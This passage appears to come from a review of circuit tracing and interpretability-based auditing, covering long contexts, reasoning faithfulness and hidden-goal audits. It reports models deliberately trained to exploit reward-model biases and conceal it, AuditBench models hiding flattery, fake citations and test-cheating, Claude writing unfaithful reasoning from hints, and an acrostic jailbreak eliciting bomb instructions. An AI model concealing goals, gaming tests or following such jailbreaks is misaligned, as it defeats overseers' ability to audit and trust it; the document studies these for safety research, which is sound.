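The groups found that "in many cases" error nodes were so common that they couldn't trace the important circuits, though they don't say how many cases. People had generated more than 7,000 attribution graphs on Neuronpedia by the time of the report, but nobody has reported how many explained anything. This experience shows that groups outside Anthropic can also get the method to work. It can't confirm or correct the one-quarter figure, especially since the models were much smaller than Haiku and their behaviour was often, in the report's word, less "exciting".

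### How to measure a success rate

To measure a success rate properly, researchers would describe a population of prompts and draw a random sample from it before making any graphs. The 260 passages on which Ameisen and colleagues computed graph scores come close to this, because the team selected them by a fixed rule. If people had also judged each graph and found 65 satisfactory, the success rate would be 25 per cent, with a confidence interval of 20 to 31 per cent. That rate would apply only to ordinary text and the 18-layer model. To measure success on refusals, researchers would have to sample prompts that lead to refusals and report the result separately, so that easier prompts could not raise the average.

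The researchers would also write down what counts as a success. For each prompt, they could state a question, such as whether the model identifies the state before it names the capital. A successful explanation would have to answer that question and correctly predict the results of experiments that nobody had yet run. The researchers would set a time limit and count every graph they couldn't explain within it as a failure. Otherwise they could keep working on a difficult graph until they found an explanation that seemed to fit, or leave it out of the count.

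The judges should not have written any of the explanations or know which method produced each one. Some explanations could be decoys written by someone who had seen only the prompt and the answer. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues ask whether a language model could simply guess the rough causal graph of a task. If judges accepted 25 per cent of the explanations based on graphs and 15 per cent of the decoys, the tool would have added much less than a reader would infer from the 25 per cent alone.

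At least two people should judge each explanation, and the study should report how far they agree beyond what chance would produce. If each accepts 25 of 100 at random, they will agree on about $0.25^2 + 0.75^2 = 62.5$ per cent of the cases. The two researchers in the earlier example agree on 86 of 100, because they accept the same 18 and reject the same 68. Cohen's kappa, a common measure that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, gives

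$$\kappa = \frac{0.86 - 0.625}{1 - 0.625} \approx 0.63.$$

Tasks with a known answer would reduce the need for such judgements. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues suggest training models on invented facts or giving them secrets, then testing whether interpretability tools can uncover these. They also propose comparing tools by how long researchers using them take to correctly explain a puzzling behaviour.

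The Qwen memory study includes a small test of this kind. The researchers took 193 questions that a memory system built on the 8-billion-parameter model had answered wrongly, and tried to identify which of the three operations had failed. They switched off a group of features for each operation in turn and chose the operation whose features had the largest effect on the answer. This method identified the right operation for 147 of the 193 questions (76.2 per cent). A language model that read the record of the system's steps was right for 141 (73.1 per cent).

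The advantage is only six cases, and another language model supplied some of the correct answers, with labels that matched human ones 79 to 84 per cent of the time. Finding the faulty operation is also a much narrower task than explaining an output. But unlike with the one-quarter figure, a reader can see how many cases there were, what counted as success and how well a simpler method did.

Finally, the researchers would publish every graph and give a reason for each failure, such as too many error nodes or an answer that depended on attention. Someone with a new prompt could then look up how often the method had worked on similar prompts before spending hours on a graph.

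## From one short prompt to long contexts

Most of the graphs described so far explain a single word that follows a sentence or two. Anthropic reported that even for prompts this short, a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits. The company expected to need a better method, and perhaps AI help interpreting the results, to handle the thousands of words in a modern model's written reasoning.

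A task can go beyond one short prompt in four ways. The input can be longer, as when a model answers a question about a contract. The output can be longer, which requires many attribution graphs because each graph explains only one output token. A researcher may want to know how the model handles a whole type of task, which means comparing many prompts. Finally, the model may work as an agent that reads files, runs programs and decides what to do next over many steps. Progress on one may not help much with the others. For example, a faster way to group features makes it easier to study thousands of short prompts, but it doesn't help anyone trace an answer through a long contract.

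### How graphs grow with the input

The largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 235 active features per token on average, so a prompt of 50 tokens has about 50 × 235 = 11,750 active features. Any $n$ features form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and each pair might have an edge between its two features.

| Length of prompt | Active features | Pairs of features |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 11,750 | 69 million |
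| 1,000 tokens | 235,000 | 28 billion |
| 100,000 tokens | 23.5 million | 276 trillion |

The real number of edges is lower, because an edge can only run from an earlier layer to a later one and can't run backwards in the text. If features are spread evenly over the layers at every position, about half of the pairs meet both conditions. For 100,000 tokens, that still leaves around 140 trillion edges, which would take up 280 terabytes at two bytes each.

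Ameisen and colleagues say that most of the time needed to build a graph goes to the backward passes, one for each target node. A longer text needs more passes, and each pass takes longer because it covers more positions. If the number of passes and the time per pass both grow at least in proportion to length, the passes for a prompt 2,000 times longer take at least 2,000 × 2,000, or 4 million, times as long.

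Computing time is hardly an obstacle on short prompts. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, attribution took from a few seconds for the smallest Qwen-3 model to a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter model. It was that fast partly because the paper limited attribution to the 7,500 most influential features, since larger graphs fit poorly in memory. At 7,500 features every two minutes, 23.5 million features would take more than four days, even if each pass were as fast as on a short prompt.

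Other studies set similar limits. *CodeCircuit* (2026) uses attribution graphs to predict whether code written by a model is correct. It keeps at most 8,192 features per graph and skips prompts longer than 550 characters, about the length of a short paragraph.

### Computing only part of the graph

Pruning removes most of a graph, so Ameisen and colleagues sometimes avoid computing the parts it would remove. Their adaptive algorithm starts at the output and calculates the edges into it. It then ranks the features found so far by their influence on the output, calculates the edges into the highest-ranked ones, and updates the ranking. It repeats these steps until it has explored a set number of nodes.

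Suppose the output gets 0.5 of its input from feature A, 0.3 from B and 0.2 from C. The algorithm explores A first and finds that A gets 0.9 of its input from D. D's influence on the output is therefore 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, which is more than B's 0.3, so the algorithm explores D next.

Now suppose that B and C both get all their input from a feature E. The influence of E is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, which is more than D's, but the algorithm can't calculate this until it has explored both B and C. If it stops after A and D, E will be missing from the graph. The omission does lower the graph's scores, because the algorithm counts unexplored nodes as errors.

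Exploring 7,500 of 23.5 million features would cut the number of backward passes by a factor of about 3,000, although each pass would still have to cover all the text before its target. Exploring so few features should work best when the answer depends on a few passages. It would probably work badly for a summary of a long report, where thousands of sentences may each contribute a little and no small set of features accounts for most of the influence.

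### Why more computing power would not be enough

Suppose someone asks a model for the notice period in a 100-page contract. The graph might show that "30 days" in clause 14 led to the answer "30". But a graph with frozen attention patterns doesn't explain how the model picked out clause 14 from similar clauses, which was the hard part of the task. Finding the right passage is likely to be a larger part of the work in longer texts, so this omission matters more there.

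Query-key attributions could fill part of the gap, but with 235 active features at each position, they have about 55,000 terms per head for each pair of positions. A text of 100,000 tokens has about 5 billion such pairs.

Reconstruction errors are also likely to do more damage in long contexts. An answer that combines facts from several parts of a document may need a longer chain of features than an acronym does, and longer chains lower the replacement score. Long documents are more likely to contain tables, code or badly scanned pages, which the transcoder may reconstruct poorly.

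Finally, someone has to read the graph, which often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges even for a short prompt and after pruning. A trained reader may spot the main mechanism in ten minutes, but understanding the whole graph takes longer. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, cite a figure of about two hours per prompt for an experienced researcher. If two hours were enough for 50 tokens and the time grew in proportion to length, explaining one output token from a 100,000-token prompt would take 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work. The time might grow more slowly, since most of a long document usually has little to do with any given word of the answer.

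### Tracing attention through long texts

One response is to study attention on its own and keep only a small part of it. Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), in *Stream*, point out that the usual techniques for analysing attention need terabytes of memory for texts longer than 100,000 tokens. At 100,000 tokens, a full attention pattern has 10 billion entries per head. At two bytes per entry, each head needs 20 gigabytes, so a model with 1,000 heads would need 20 terabytes.

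The Sparse Tracing technique uses dynamic sparse attention, which selects which connections to keep for each text separately. This greatly reduces the computing resources needed to see where a model attends in a long context, but the researcher gives up the features. An attention pattern may connect clause 14 with the answer, but it doesn't show what the model took from the clause or what the MLP layers did with it. The 100,000-token figure refers to the computing resources the older techniques need, so it is not evidence that anyone has explained an answer at that length.

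*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* retrains a model to remove most of its attention connections. It also tests this method on longer texts, using Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, with a window of 8,192 tokens. After retraining, only about 0.4 per cent of the model's attention was active. If this figure refers to pairs of positions, each head still has, on average, about 134,000 active connections out of 34 million.

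In one test, the sparse model had to find a fact hidden in a long text. It succeeded in 91.9 per cent of cases, and an ordinary version with the same additional training succeeded in 91.8 per cent. On a similar test with a hidden passkey, the figures were 92.2 and 92.5 per cent. These results suggest that the retraining doesn't damage retrieval, but they don't show that a person could explain how the model found the information. The researchers call the experiment preliminary and describe interpretability at 64,000 to 128,000 tokens as an open challenge for the field.

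### Graphs of answers based on retrieved documents

Another way to shrink a graph is to merge its nodes. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this to study systems that search for relevant passages and add them to the prompt. These systems often give a wrong answer even when the passages contain the right one.

The researchers traced features in the usual way, with transcoders and frozen attention patterns, then added up the contributions of all the features at each token. An edge in the merged graph shows how much one token contributed to another. For a 1,000-token prompt with 100 active features per token, merging each token's features into one node would reduce the graph from 100,000 nodes to 1,000, and the possible connections from about 5 billion to 500,000.

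Guo and colleagues used three collections of questions that require combining facts from several passages. For each question, they retrieved a context of fixed size and had Llama 3 8B write out its reasoning and answer. From each collection they took 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers, as judged by another language model, and compared the shapes of their graphs. The graphs for correct answers tended to have longer paths and more connections, with influence spread over more tokens. Correct answers also relied more on the middle layers, roughly 8 to 18, while incorrect answers relied more on early layers. They found similar differences in Qwen-3 8B.

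The researchers interpret the shorter paths as a sign that the model matched the wording of a passage without properly using the question. In a second experiment, they mixed helpful passages with distracting ones. When the model answered correctly, the question kept influencing how it used the passages, but when it failed, the passages' influence increasingly outweighed the question's. Strengthening the question's influence while the model was answering reduced errors.

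This is one of the few uses of attribution graphs on something close to an everyday task. The statistics alone don't establish that shallow processing causes the errors, because a difficult question could produce both a wrong answer and a differently shaped graph. The experiment that strengthened the question is better evidence of a cause. Merging the features also removes most of what made the original graphs informative. A researcher can still see that a word influenced the answer, but not whether the model used it as a name, a date or the start of an acronym.

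### Choosing which output tokens to explain

A 500-token answer has 500 possible graphs, one for each token, and researchers have to choose which ones to draw. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user hides the word "bomb" in the first letters of "Babies Outlive Mustard Block" to trick Claude into giving instructions for making a bomb. Claude begins to comply and refuses only after finishing a sentence. The researchers found that features for correct grammar and consistency helped keep the sentence going. A graph for the first word of the instructions and a graph for the first word of the refusal would therefore explain opposite decisions in the same answer.

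Sometimes one point in the text affects many later words. When Claude wrote a line to rhyme with "grab it", features for "rabbit" were active before the line began. Suppressing them led to a line ending in "habit", and adding features for "green" led to one ending in "green". An experiment at a single position revealed something about the whole line, but finding such a position in several pages of reasoning would be much harder than in a couplet.

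In a long answer, later tokens also depend on the tokens the model has already written. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, criticise methods that relate each generated token directly to the prompt and ignore the generated tokens in between. Suppose, for illustration, that a final answer gets 0.1 of its support directly from a number in the question and 0.9 from an intermediate result that the model wrote down. If the intermediate result depends only on that number, the number's full influence is 0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1, but a method that counts only direct influence would report 0.1.

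Walker and Ewetz therefore include the influence of generated tokens on one another. Despite the shared name, their attribution graphs assign credit to parts of the text instead of tracing features inside the model. Such a graph can show which earlier statement a conclusion depends on, but not how the model got from one to the other.

### Comparing written reasoning with the computation

Researchers often trace long outputs to check whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it describes how the model actually reached its answer. In one Anthropic example, Claude wrote out its steps for a problem that required the square root of 0.64, and the researchers found features for the intermediate step of computing the square root of 64. In another, Claude wrote that it had calculated the cosine of a large number, but the researchers found no sign of a calculation. When the user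 included a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards from the hinted answer to find intermediate steps that would lead to it.

The evidence that the model reasoned backward from the hint is stronger than the evidence that it did no real calculation. The researchers could see the hint influencing the supposed calculation, but they may have failed to find a real one only because the transcoder lacks the relevant features.

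Tracing every token of a long answer would be impractical. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) applies circuit tracing only to selected reasoning tokens and builds a compact graph for each sentence. For a text of 2,000 tokens in 100 sentences, selecting three tokens per sentence would mean tracing 300 tokens instead of 2,000. This shortcut depends on selecting the right tokens, because a decisive step at any other token would not be traced separately.

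Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, go further and automate the analysis of the graphs. They wanted to detect mistakes in individual reasoning steps, which is different from detecting unfaithfulness, since a written step can accurately describe a mistaken calculation. They replaced the MLP layers of Llama 3.1 8B with per-layer transcoders and built one graph for each step. After pruning each graph, they computed statistics such as the number of active features in each layer, the strength of their influence and how densely they were connected. They then trained a classifier to predict from these statistics whether the step was wrong.

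They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen wrong step a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing scores 50 per cent, and a perfect classifier scores 100 per cent.

| Task | Graph classifier | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 92.5 | 76.5 |
| Logical expressions | 75.9 | 58.8 |
| School mathematics problems | 70.2 | 62.6 |

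The classifier beat every method that used only the model's outputs or its raw activations, so the shape of a graph carries some information about errors. But the scores can make the classifier look more useful in practice than it is. To catch 95 per cent of the wrong steps in the logic task, it also had to flag 79 per cent of the correct ones. Only 0.2 per cent of the steps in that task were wrong, so out of 100,000 steps it would catch 190 of the 200 errors and wrongly flag about 79,000 correct steps. In arithmetic, where it did best, it still flagged 37 per cent of the correct steps.

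Zhao and colleagues also found that errors look different in different kinds of tasks, so a classifier trained on arithmetic can't be relied on to find errors in logic. They studied a model that writes simple step-by-step answers because newer reasoning models search and backtrack, which makes a single step harder to isolate.

The classifier uses only the graph's shape, so it doesn't require hours of human reading, but it outputs an error score with no explanation. The researchers recovered part of the explanation by identifying the most informative statistics. They used these to choose individual features to change, which corrected some of the model's mistakes. They consider the procedure too resource-intensive for a practical check and present it as a scientific instrument.

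### One task, several circuits

Researchers who want a general explanation often pick a task, study many prompts and describe the average circuit. This assumes that the model solves all the prompts in roughly the same way. In *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on indirect object identification, one of the most thoroughly studied tasks in the field. The model has to complete a sentence such as "When Kelly and Daniel went to the park, Daniel gave a book to" with the recipient's name, here "Kelly".

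They wrote 15 versions of the surrounding wording and combined each with two orders of the names, "Kelly and Daniel" or "Daniel and Kelly". With 100 examples of each combination, they had 3,000 prompts. For GPT-2 small, Pythia 160M and Gemma-2-2B, they then traced a separate circuit for every prompt that the model completed correctly.

Their method uses no transcoders. It starts from the parts of the model that directly affect the answer and works backwards through the attention heads. For each head, it looks for a small set of signals from earlier parts whose removal would make the head attend much less to the word in question. It also accounts for the fact that more attention to one word leaves less for the others, which the query-key attributions described earlier leave out. But it treats each MLP layer as a single block, so the circuits don't show what happens inside the layer.

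To compare two circuits, the researchers treated each as a set of components and calculated the Jaccard distance,

$$d(A,B) = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The distance is 0 for identical circuits and 1 for circuits that share no components. If two circuits have 40 components each and share 30, they contain 50 distinct components in total, so their distance is 1 − 30/50 = 0.4.

None of the three models had a single circuit for the task. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear families according to the order of the names. Pythia 160M is about the same size and has a similar design, but its circuits grouped mainly by the surrounding wording. In Gemma-2-2B, the largest of the three, the families were much less distinct. The circuits for two prompts with the same template differed nearly as much as those for two prompts chosen from the whole set.

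How different the circuits look depends partly on how much detail the description includes. The families were clearest when the researchers distinguished the particular signals passing between components, and less clear when they compared only the components or their connections. Still, the mechanism shown in an attribution graph for one wording may not apply after a small change, such as swapping two names.

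The families can also save work, because a person can study one representative circuit from each. Franco and colleagues choose the circuit with the smallest average distance to the others in its family. At two hours per graph, a person would need 6,000 hours to study 3,000 prompts but only four hours to study one representative from each of two families. This works for GPT-2 small. In Gemma-2-2B, prompts with the same template have less in common, so a reader would learn less about the rest from a representative.

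### Grouping features automatically

Studying many prompts would also be easier if researchers didn't have to build supernodes by hand. Birardi and Paulo's method, probe prompting, starts with a prompt such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". A language model identifies the main concepts and writes four or five new sentences about them, such as "A state in the United States is Texas". Probe prompting then records where each feature is most active across all the sentences.

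One feature was most active on the word "is" in the original prompt, so it looked like a feature for that word. In the new sentences, it was active on "is", "the" or "as", always shortly before the word "capital". The program therefore labelled it "say capital". Fixed rules assign every feature to a group, so a researcher can check why a feature is in its group and move it if necessary.

For the Dallas prompt, the program started with 1,182 features from Gemma-2-2B and put 458 of them into eight supernodes. A published, hand-annotated graph had only 21 features in five supernodes. The program's graph scored higher on completeness (0.83 against 0.70) and replacement (0.53 against 0.30). But it left out more than 60 per cent of the features the program started with, and 458 features are much harder for a person to check than 21.

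To test the supernodes, the researchers tried to change the model's answer by suppressing the supernodes for one state and amplifying those for another, without freezing attention. With Dallas as the target, automatic supernodes changed the answer to "Austin" for 40 of the 49 other states, and human-made ones did so for 38. Random features never succeeded, and features chosen only for their high influence succeeded for at most 6.

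This suggests that the automatic groups are about as useful as human ones for this purpose, but the comparison is narrow because only the Dallas graph had human labels. The program made the groups for the other 49 states in both cases. The swap worked for 72.8 per cent of all 2,450 pairs of states. It worked for 78 per cent of pairs in a test about book authors, 42 per cent in one about company founders, and 19 per cent in one about painters.

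For each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried several combinations of groups and searched for a strength that worked, so these are best-case figures. They gave the random features the same advantage, so the difference between the two is convincing, but it doesn't show how much the groups normally contribute.

All these prompts are single sentences with a known structure. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, an earlier post about the method, reports low confidence that the method would generalise to long reasoning, adversarial prompts or larger models without changes. The later swap experiments don't address any of these three cases. A long document may also contain hundreds of relevant concepts, so four or five probe sentences would not be enough.

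### Agents that work over many steps

Explaining an agent's behavior involves all these difficulties. An agent may read a long file, write a plan, run a program, read the result and revise the plan, calling the model at each step. A search found no published attribution graph that covers an entire task of this kind. The closest example is the Qwen-3 memory study from the previous section, which examined each memory operation separately on short prompts.

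Suppose an agent takes 40 steps and writes 500 tokens at each. A graph for every token would mean 20,000 graphs. Computing them would take about two weeks at one minute each, and reading them would take 40,000 hours at two hours each. In practice, a researcher would start from one suspicious action and work backwards. If the action depended on a note the agent wrote 30 steps earlier, the researcher would next have to explain the important words in the note, perhaps by tracing them to a web page the agent had read before writing it.

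This trail can also break, because agents often replace the text of earlier work with a summary to save space. Later calls to the model then include only the summary of that work, and a graph for a later action starts from the summary's words, just as it would from words typed by a user. If the agent went wrong because the summary left out a warning, the graph can't show the warning. The researcher would have to go back to the call that produced the summary to find out why the model omitted the warning.

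## What an audit can claim from these tools

Before a developer releases a model, auditors may examine it for dangerous behaviour and hidden goals. An audit claim is a statement about the model's properties, such as that it has or lacks a hidden goal, offered as evidence for a safety decision. Circuit tracing explains single outputs, but a safety decision usually depends on how the model will behave in general.

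### From one answer to the whole model

Suppose someone asks a model for the best ingredient to put in a soup, and it answers "Chocolate". An auditor who investigates this answer might end up making any of four claims:

- On this prompt, a certain group of features made "Chocolate" more probable.
- The same features cause odd recommendations on many other prompts.
- The model has a hidden goal, which the odd recommendations serve.
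- The model has no hidden goal.

To support the claim about one prompt, the auditor needs accurate labels for the features and an experiment showing that perturbing them in the original model has the predicted effect. A partial graph may be good enough, because the auditor can confirm that these features contributed without knowing what else did. An unfaithful substitute is a bigger problem, because it may reach the output through steps that the original model doesn't use.

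To support the claim about many prompts, the auditor also has to show that the features are active on a fair sample of those prompts and that suppressing the features makes the odd recommendations rarer. This requires new experiments, though not a new graph for every prompt. Franco and colleagues found that swapping two names in a sentence can change the circuit, so a graph for one prompt about soup is weak evidence about how the model handles prompts about cakes.

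A hidden goal is harder to establish than a behaviour, because a model could recommend chocolate out of habit rather than to achieve a goal. The auditor needs evidence that the same goal underlies several behaviours, for instance that the model pursues it in situations its training never covered. A feature labelled "pleasing the grader" would not be enough, since a model can represent an idea without acting on it.

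The claim that the model has no hidden goal depends on whether the audit could have detected one. At least some of the prompts must be ones where a goal would affect the answer. The dictionary must contain features for the goal, the goal must work through parts of the model that the graph covers, and the person reading the graph must recognise it. A partial graph is therefore a serious weakness, because the missing part could contain the goal. Short prompts are also a serious weakness if the goal only affects the model's behaviour late in a long task.

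### The chance of missing a hidden goal

Suppose an auditor studies five prompts on which a hidden goal affects the answer, and each has an independent 25 per cent chance of being one that the tool can explain. The 25 per cent is borrowed from Anthropic's rough success rate and serves only as an illustration. The chance that at least one of the five exposes the goal is

$$1 - 0.75^5 \approx 0.76.$$

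The word "independent" matters a great deal in this calculation. If the goal works through a mechanism that the tool can't see, such as attention patterns that the graph treats as fixed, all five prompts fail for the same reason and the chance is zero. An auditor usually doesn't know which situation applies. Let $v$ be the probability that the tool can see the mechanism at all, and $q$ the chance of success on each prompt if it can. With $n$ prompts, the chance of finding the goal is

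$$v\left(1-(1-q)^n\right).$$

If $v$ and $q$ are both 0.5, each prompt still has a 25 per cent chance of success on average. But the chance of finding the goal with five prompts is now only 48 per cent, and extra prompts cannot raise it above 50 per cent.

An auditor has reason to doubt that $v$ is close to 1. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known, and the SAEs recovered only 9 per cent of those features. Features may be easier or harder to recover from real models, but an auditor can't assume that a dictionary includes the feature that matters.

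The auditor also doesn't know in advance which prompts would reveal the goal. If the goal affects one prompt in 200 and the auditor studies 100 random prompts, the chance of finding it is about 12 per cent, even with a tool that can detect the mechanism and explains a quarter of prompts.

How much a failed search counts as evidence against a hidden goal depends on how likely the search was to find one. Suppose the auditor initially puts the chance that the model has a hidden goal at 10 per cent, and the method never raises a false alarm. If the search had a 76 per cent chance of finding a goal, finding nothing should lower the auditor's estimate to about 2.6 per cent. If it had a 48 per cent chance, the estimate should fall to about 5.5 per cent. If the tool can't detect the mechanism, the estimate should stay at 10 per cent, however many prompts the auditor has studied.

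### A model with a known hidden goal

Anthropic's March 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku includes an experiment on a model with a hidden goal. Marks and colleagues had trained a variant of Haiku to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They first trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

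The model also became more likely to act on biases that this second stage of training did not cover. For example, it would end a poem with a verse about having written the poem. This suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models, and not just 47 separate habits.

The researchers trained a CLT with 10 million features on this model. In ordinary documents, one feature was active almost only on text about the fictional study and its biases. They then tested this feature on 100 short questions and statements. It was active on all 100 when they were formatted as messages from a human to an assistant. Without the chat format, it was active on only one, a request for a poem about Paris.

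Researchers found several similar features and suppressed them to see whether the odd behaviour would stop. The probability of starting the extra verse fell from about 48 to 12 per cent. After a list of law schools, the model normally advised the user to call the emergency services in 42 per cent of 50 sampled answers and to vote in 56 per cent. Suppressing the features reduced these rates to 6 and 0 per cent.

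On the soup question, the bias features supported the answer "Chocolate" only weakly. Ordinary recipe features supported it more strongly, so training seems to have given the model a separate habit of mentioning chocolate. Setting the bias features to negative values still changed the answer to "vegetables". An auditor who saw only this experiment might conclude that the hidden goal was the main cause, although the graph suggests that it was a minor one.

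The experiments on the poem and the law schools are good evidence that the features influence several behaviours, including some that training never rewarded. But the researchers already knew the goal, and the CLT's training data included the documents that described that goal. To someone without this knowledge, a feature that is active in every conversation might look like one of many that respond to the chat format. The case is therefore better evidence that circuit tracing can confirm a suspected goal than that it can find an unknown one.

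### Auditors who didn't know the goal

Marks and colleagues also ran a blind test in which four human teams looked for the goal without knowing what it was. Three teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). This is encouraging for auditing, but it doesn't show how much SAEs helped. Marks and colleagues also used simpler techniques, such as making the model write the user's next message, in which it might reveal things it had learned to hide as the assistant.

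People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore gave the task to an AI agent that could talk to the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools. In one example, the agent used interpretability to hypothesise that the model recommends bottled water too often, then confirmed it.

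The agent could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but it failed with an SAE whose training data left those documents out. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) draws two worrying lessons from this. Using an SAE may mainly be a complicated way to search for incriminating documents, and an SAE may miss concepts that are rare or only implicit in its training data. If a real model developed a hidden goal by accident, there might be no document describing it.

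Anthropic has since published an open model with the same kind of hidden goal. Its researchers found a relevant feature in this model too, but they ran no auditing game, so they were unsure whether the feature would have helped a team find the goal.

### Descriptions in plain English

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed a tool that does without a dictionary, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser takes an activation $h$ from one layer and writes a short text $z$ about it. The reconstructor reads only this text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average of

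$$\left\|h - AR(z)\right\|^2,$$

where $AR(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. The NLAs in the paper explain 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations, on a scale where always guessing the average activation would score 0.

The formula doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. To get readable text, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5 and then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from that style.

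Another test applied the NLA to the model that aimed to score well with reward models. This time the training text for both the NLA and the SAE excluded the invented documents. In a typical successful run, an agent asked the model for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and read NLA output that described this as a known reward model bias. SAEs didn't reliably improve the agent's success, whichever other tools it had. They revealed features for single habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not the aim that connected those habits.

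The comparison has several limits. The NLA began as a copy of the audited model, so it already had some implicit knowledge of the fictional study. After finding that an earlier grading rule gave too little credit for evidence from inside the model, the researchers changed it to give more, which may have favoured NLAs. When the agent could search only the text from the model's first stage of training, which contained the documents, the search worked well and the NLA didn't help.

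The choice of layer mattered too. NLAs trained on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model often mentioned individual biases but never mentioned reward models. An auditor who studied only that layer could have accurately reported that the NLA never mentioned the goal.

NLA descriptions also contain fabrications. For a poem about a rabbit, for example, they quoted earlier lines that didn't exist. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more often correct than details, and that a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighbouring tokens. They could check this only for statements about the text the model was reading, because they had nothing to compare with statements about what the model believes or intends.

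Šekrst and Geld argue that the test itself is flawed, because a text can identify an activation without explaining it correctly. They imagine a description with two claims: that the state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first claim. If so, a false second claim wouldn't lower the score, as long as its wording barely changed the reconstructed activation.

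Experiments on the model can provide some of the missing evidence. In one experiment, a system prompt offered Claude Opus 4.6 a reward for even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's own activation. Opus then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change.

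Šekrst and Geld accept that this state influences the choice, but they think it could be a representation of the instructions or a leaning towards certain outputs rather than a belief about rewards. An auditor can therefore claim that changing this state changes the answer, but needs a further argument to call it a belief.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

All these audits concern a single hidden goal, so their results may depend on its peculiarities. *AuditBench* covers 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, to have one behaviour each. They instilled each behaviour in two ways, through documents that describe it and through conversations that display it. They then used two kinds of training to stop the models from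 confessing, which produced 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. Each run ended with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and counted as a success if any of them was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent without looking inside the model. It used another language model to write many different pieces of text for the audited model to continue.

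SAEs gave little benefit for any type of model, but they did help with one model that was sceptical about AI regulation when users discussed specific laws. The agent exposed this in 1 of 16 runs using conversation alone. With SAEs, it noticed features for AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in 8 of 16 runs. With each of three other tools, it succeeded in 14 or 15.

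Useful evidence didn't always lead the agent to the right conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected. The SAE showed features for competitive programming, a good clue, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. The gap may narrow as agents improve, and a skilled person might have used the same clue better.

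These results apply more to lists of features than to circuit tracing. The agent saw SAE features from one layer on 50 general prompts. None of the 13 sets of tools included attribution graphs, so *AuditBench* provides no comparable evidence for or against them.

Even so, an audit that finds no hidden goal does not show that the model has none. Every model in the benchmark had a hidden behaviour, and the agent often missed it. The hardest group had learned from conversations and then received the stronger training against confession. For these models, the agent's success rate averaged 22.2 per cent across the sets of tools. Real cases could be harder, because each benchmark model was trained on one narrow behaviour, which leaves traces that are relatively easy to find.

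Internal tools can still be useful in an audit. Sheshadri and colleagues mention another auditing game, in which Taylor and others found that talking to the models was not enough to identify those that deliberately underperformed on tests.

### Detecting harmful requests

Another way to judge SAEs is to give them a task that simpler methods can also do. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested them on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They wanted detectors that would still work on new kinds of jailbreak, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards.

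The team compared SAE features with a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of all the numbers in an activation. It learns the weights from examples people have labelled harmful or harmless. The team expected a detector based on a few readable features to generalise better, since it would have less chance to learn accidental patterns in the training prompts.

The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A detector based on one SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. A detector that combined about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on new ones. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half of the gap with the linear probe.

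The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. This probe did worse on the new jailbreaks than one trained on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE failed to reconstruct some of the relevant information. In an attribution graph, that information would end up in error nodes.

SAEs did help the team find mistakes in its data, such as differences in formatting between harmful and harmless prompts. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that simple methods without SAEs could find accidental patterns and poor data about as well.

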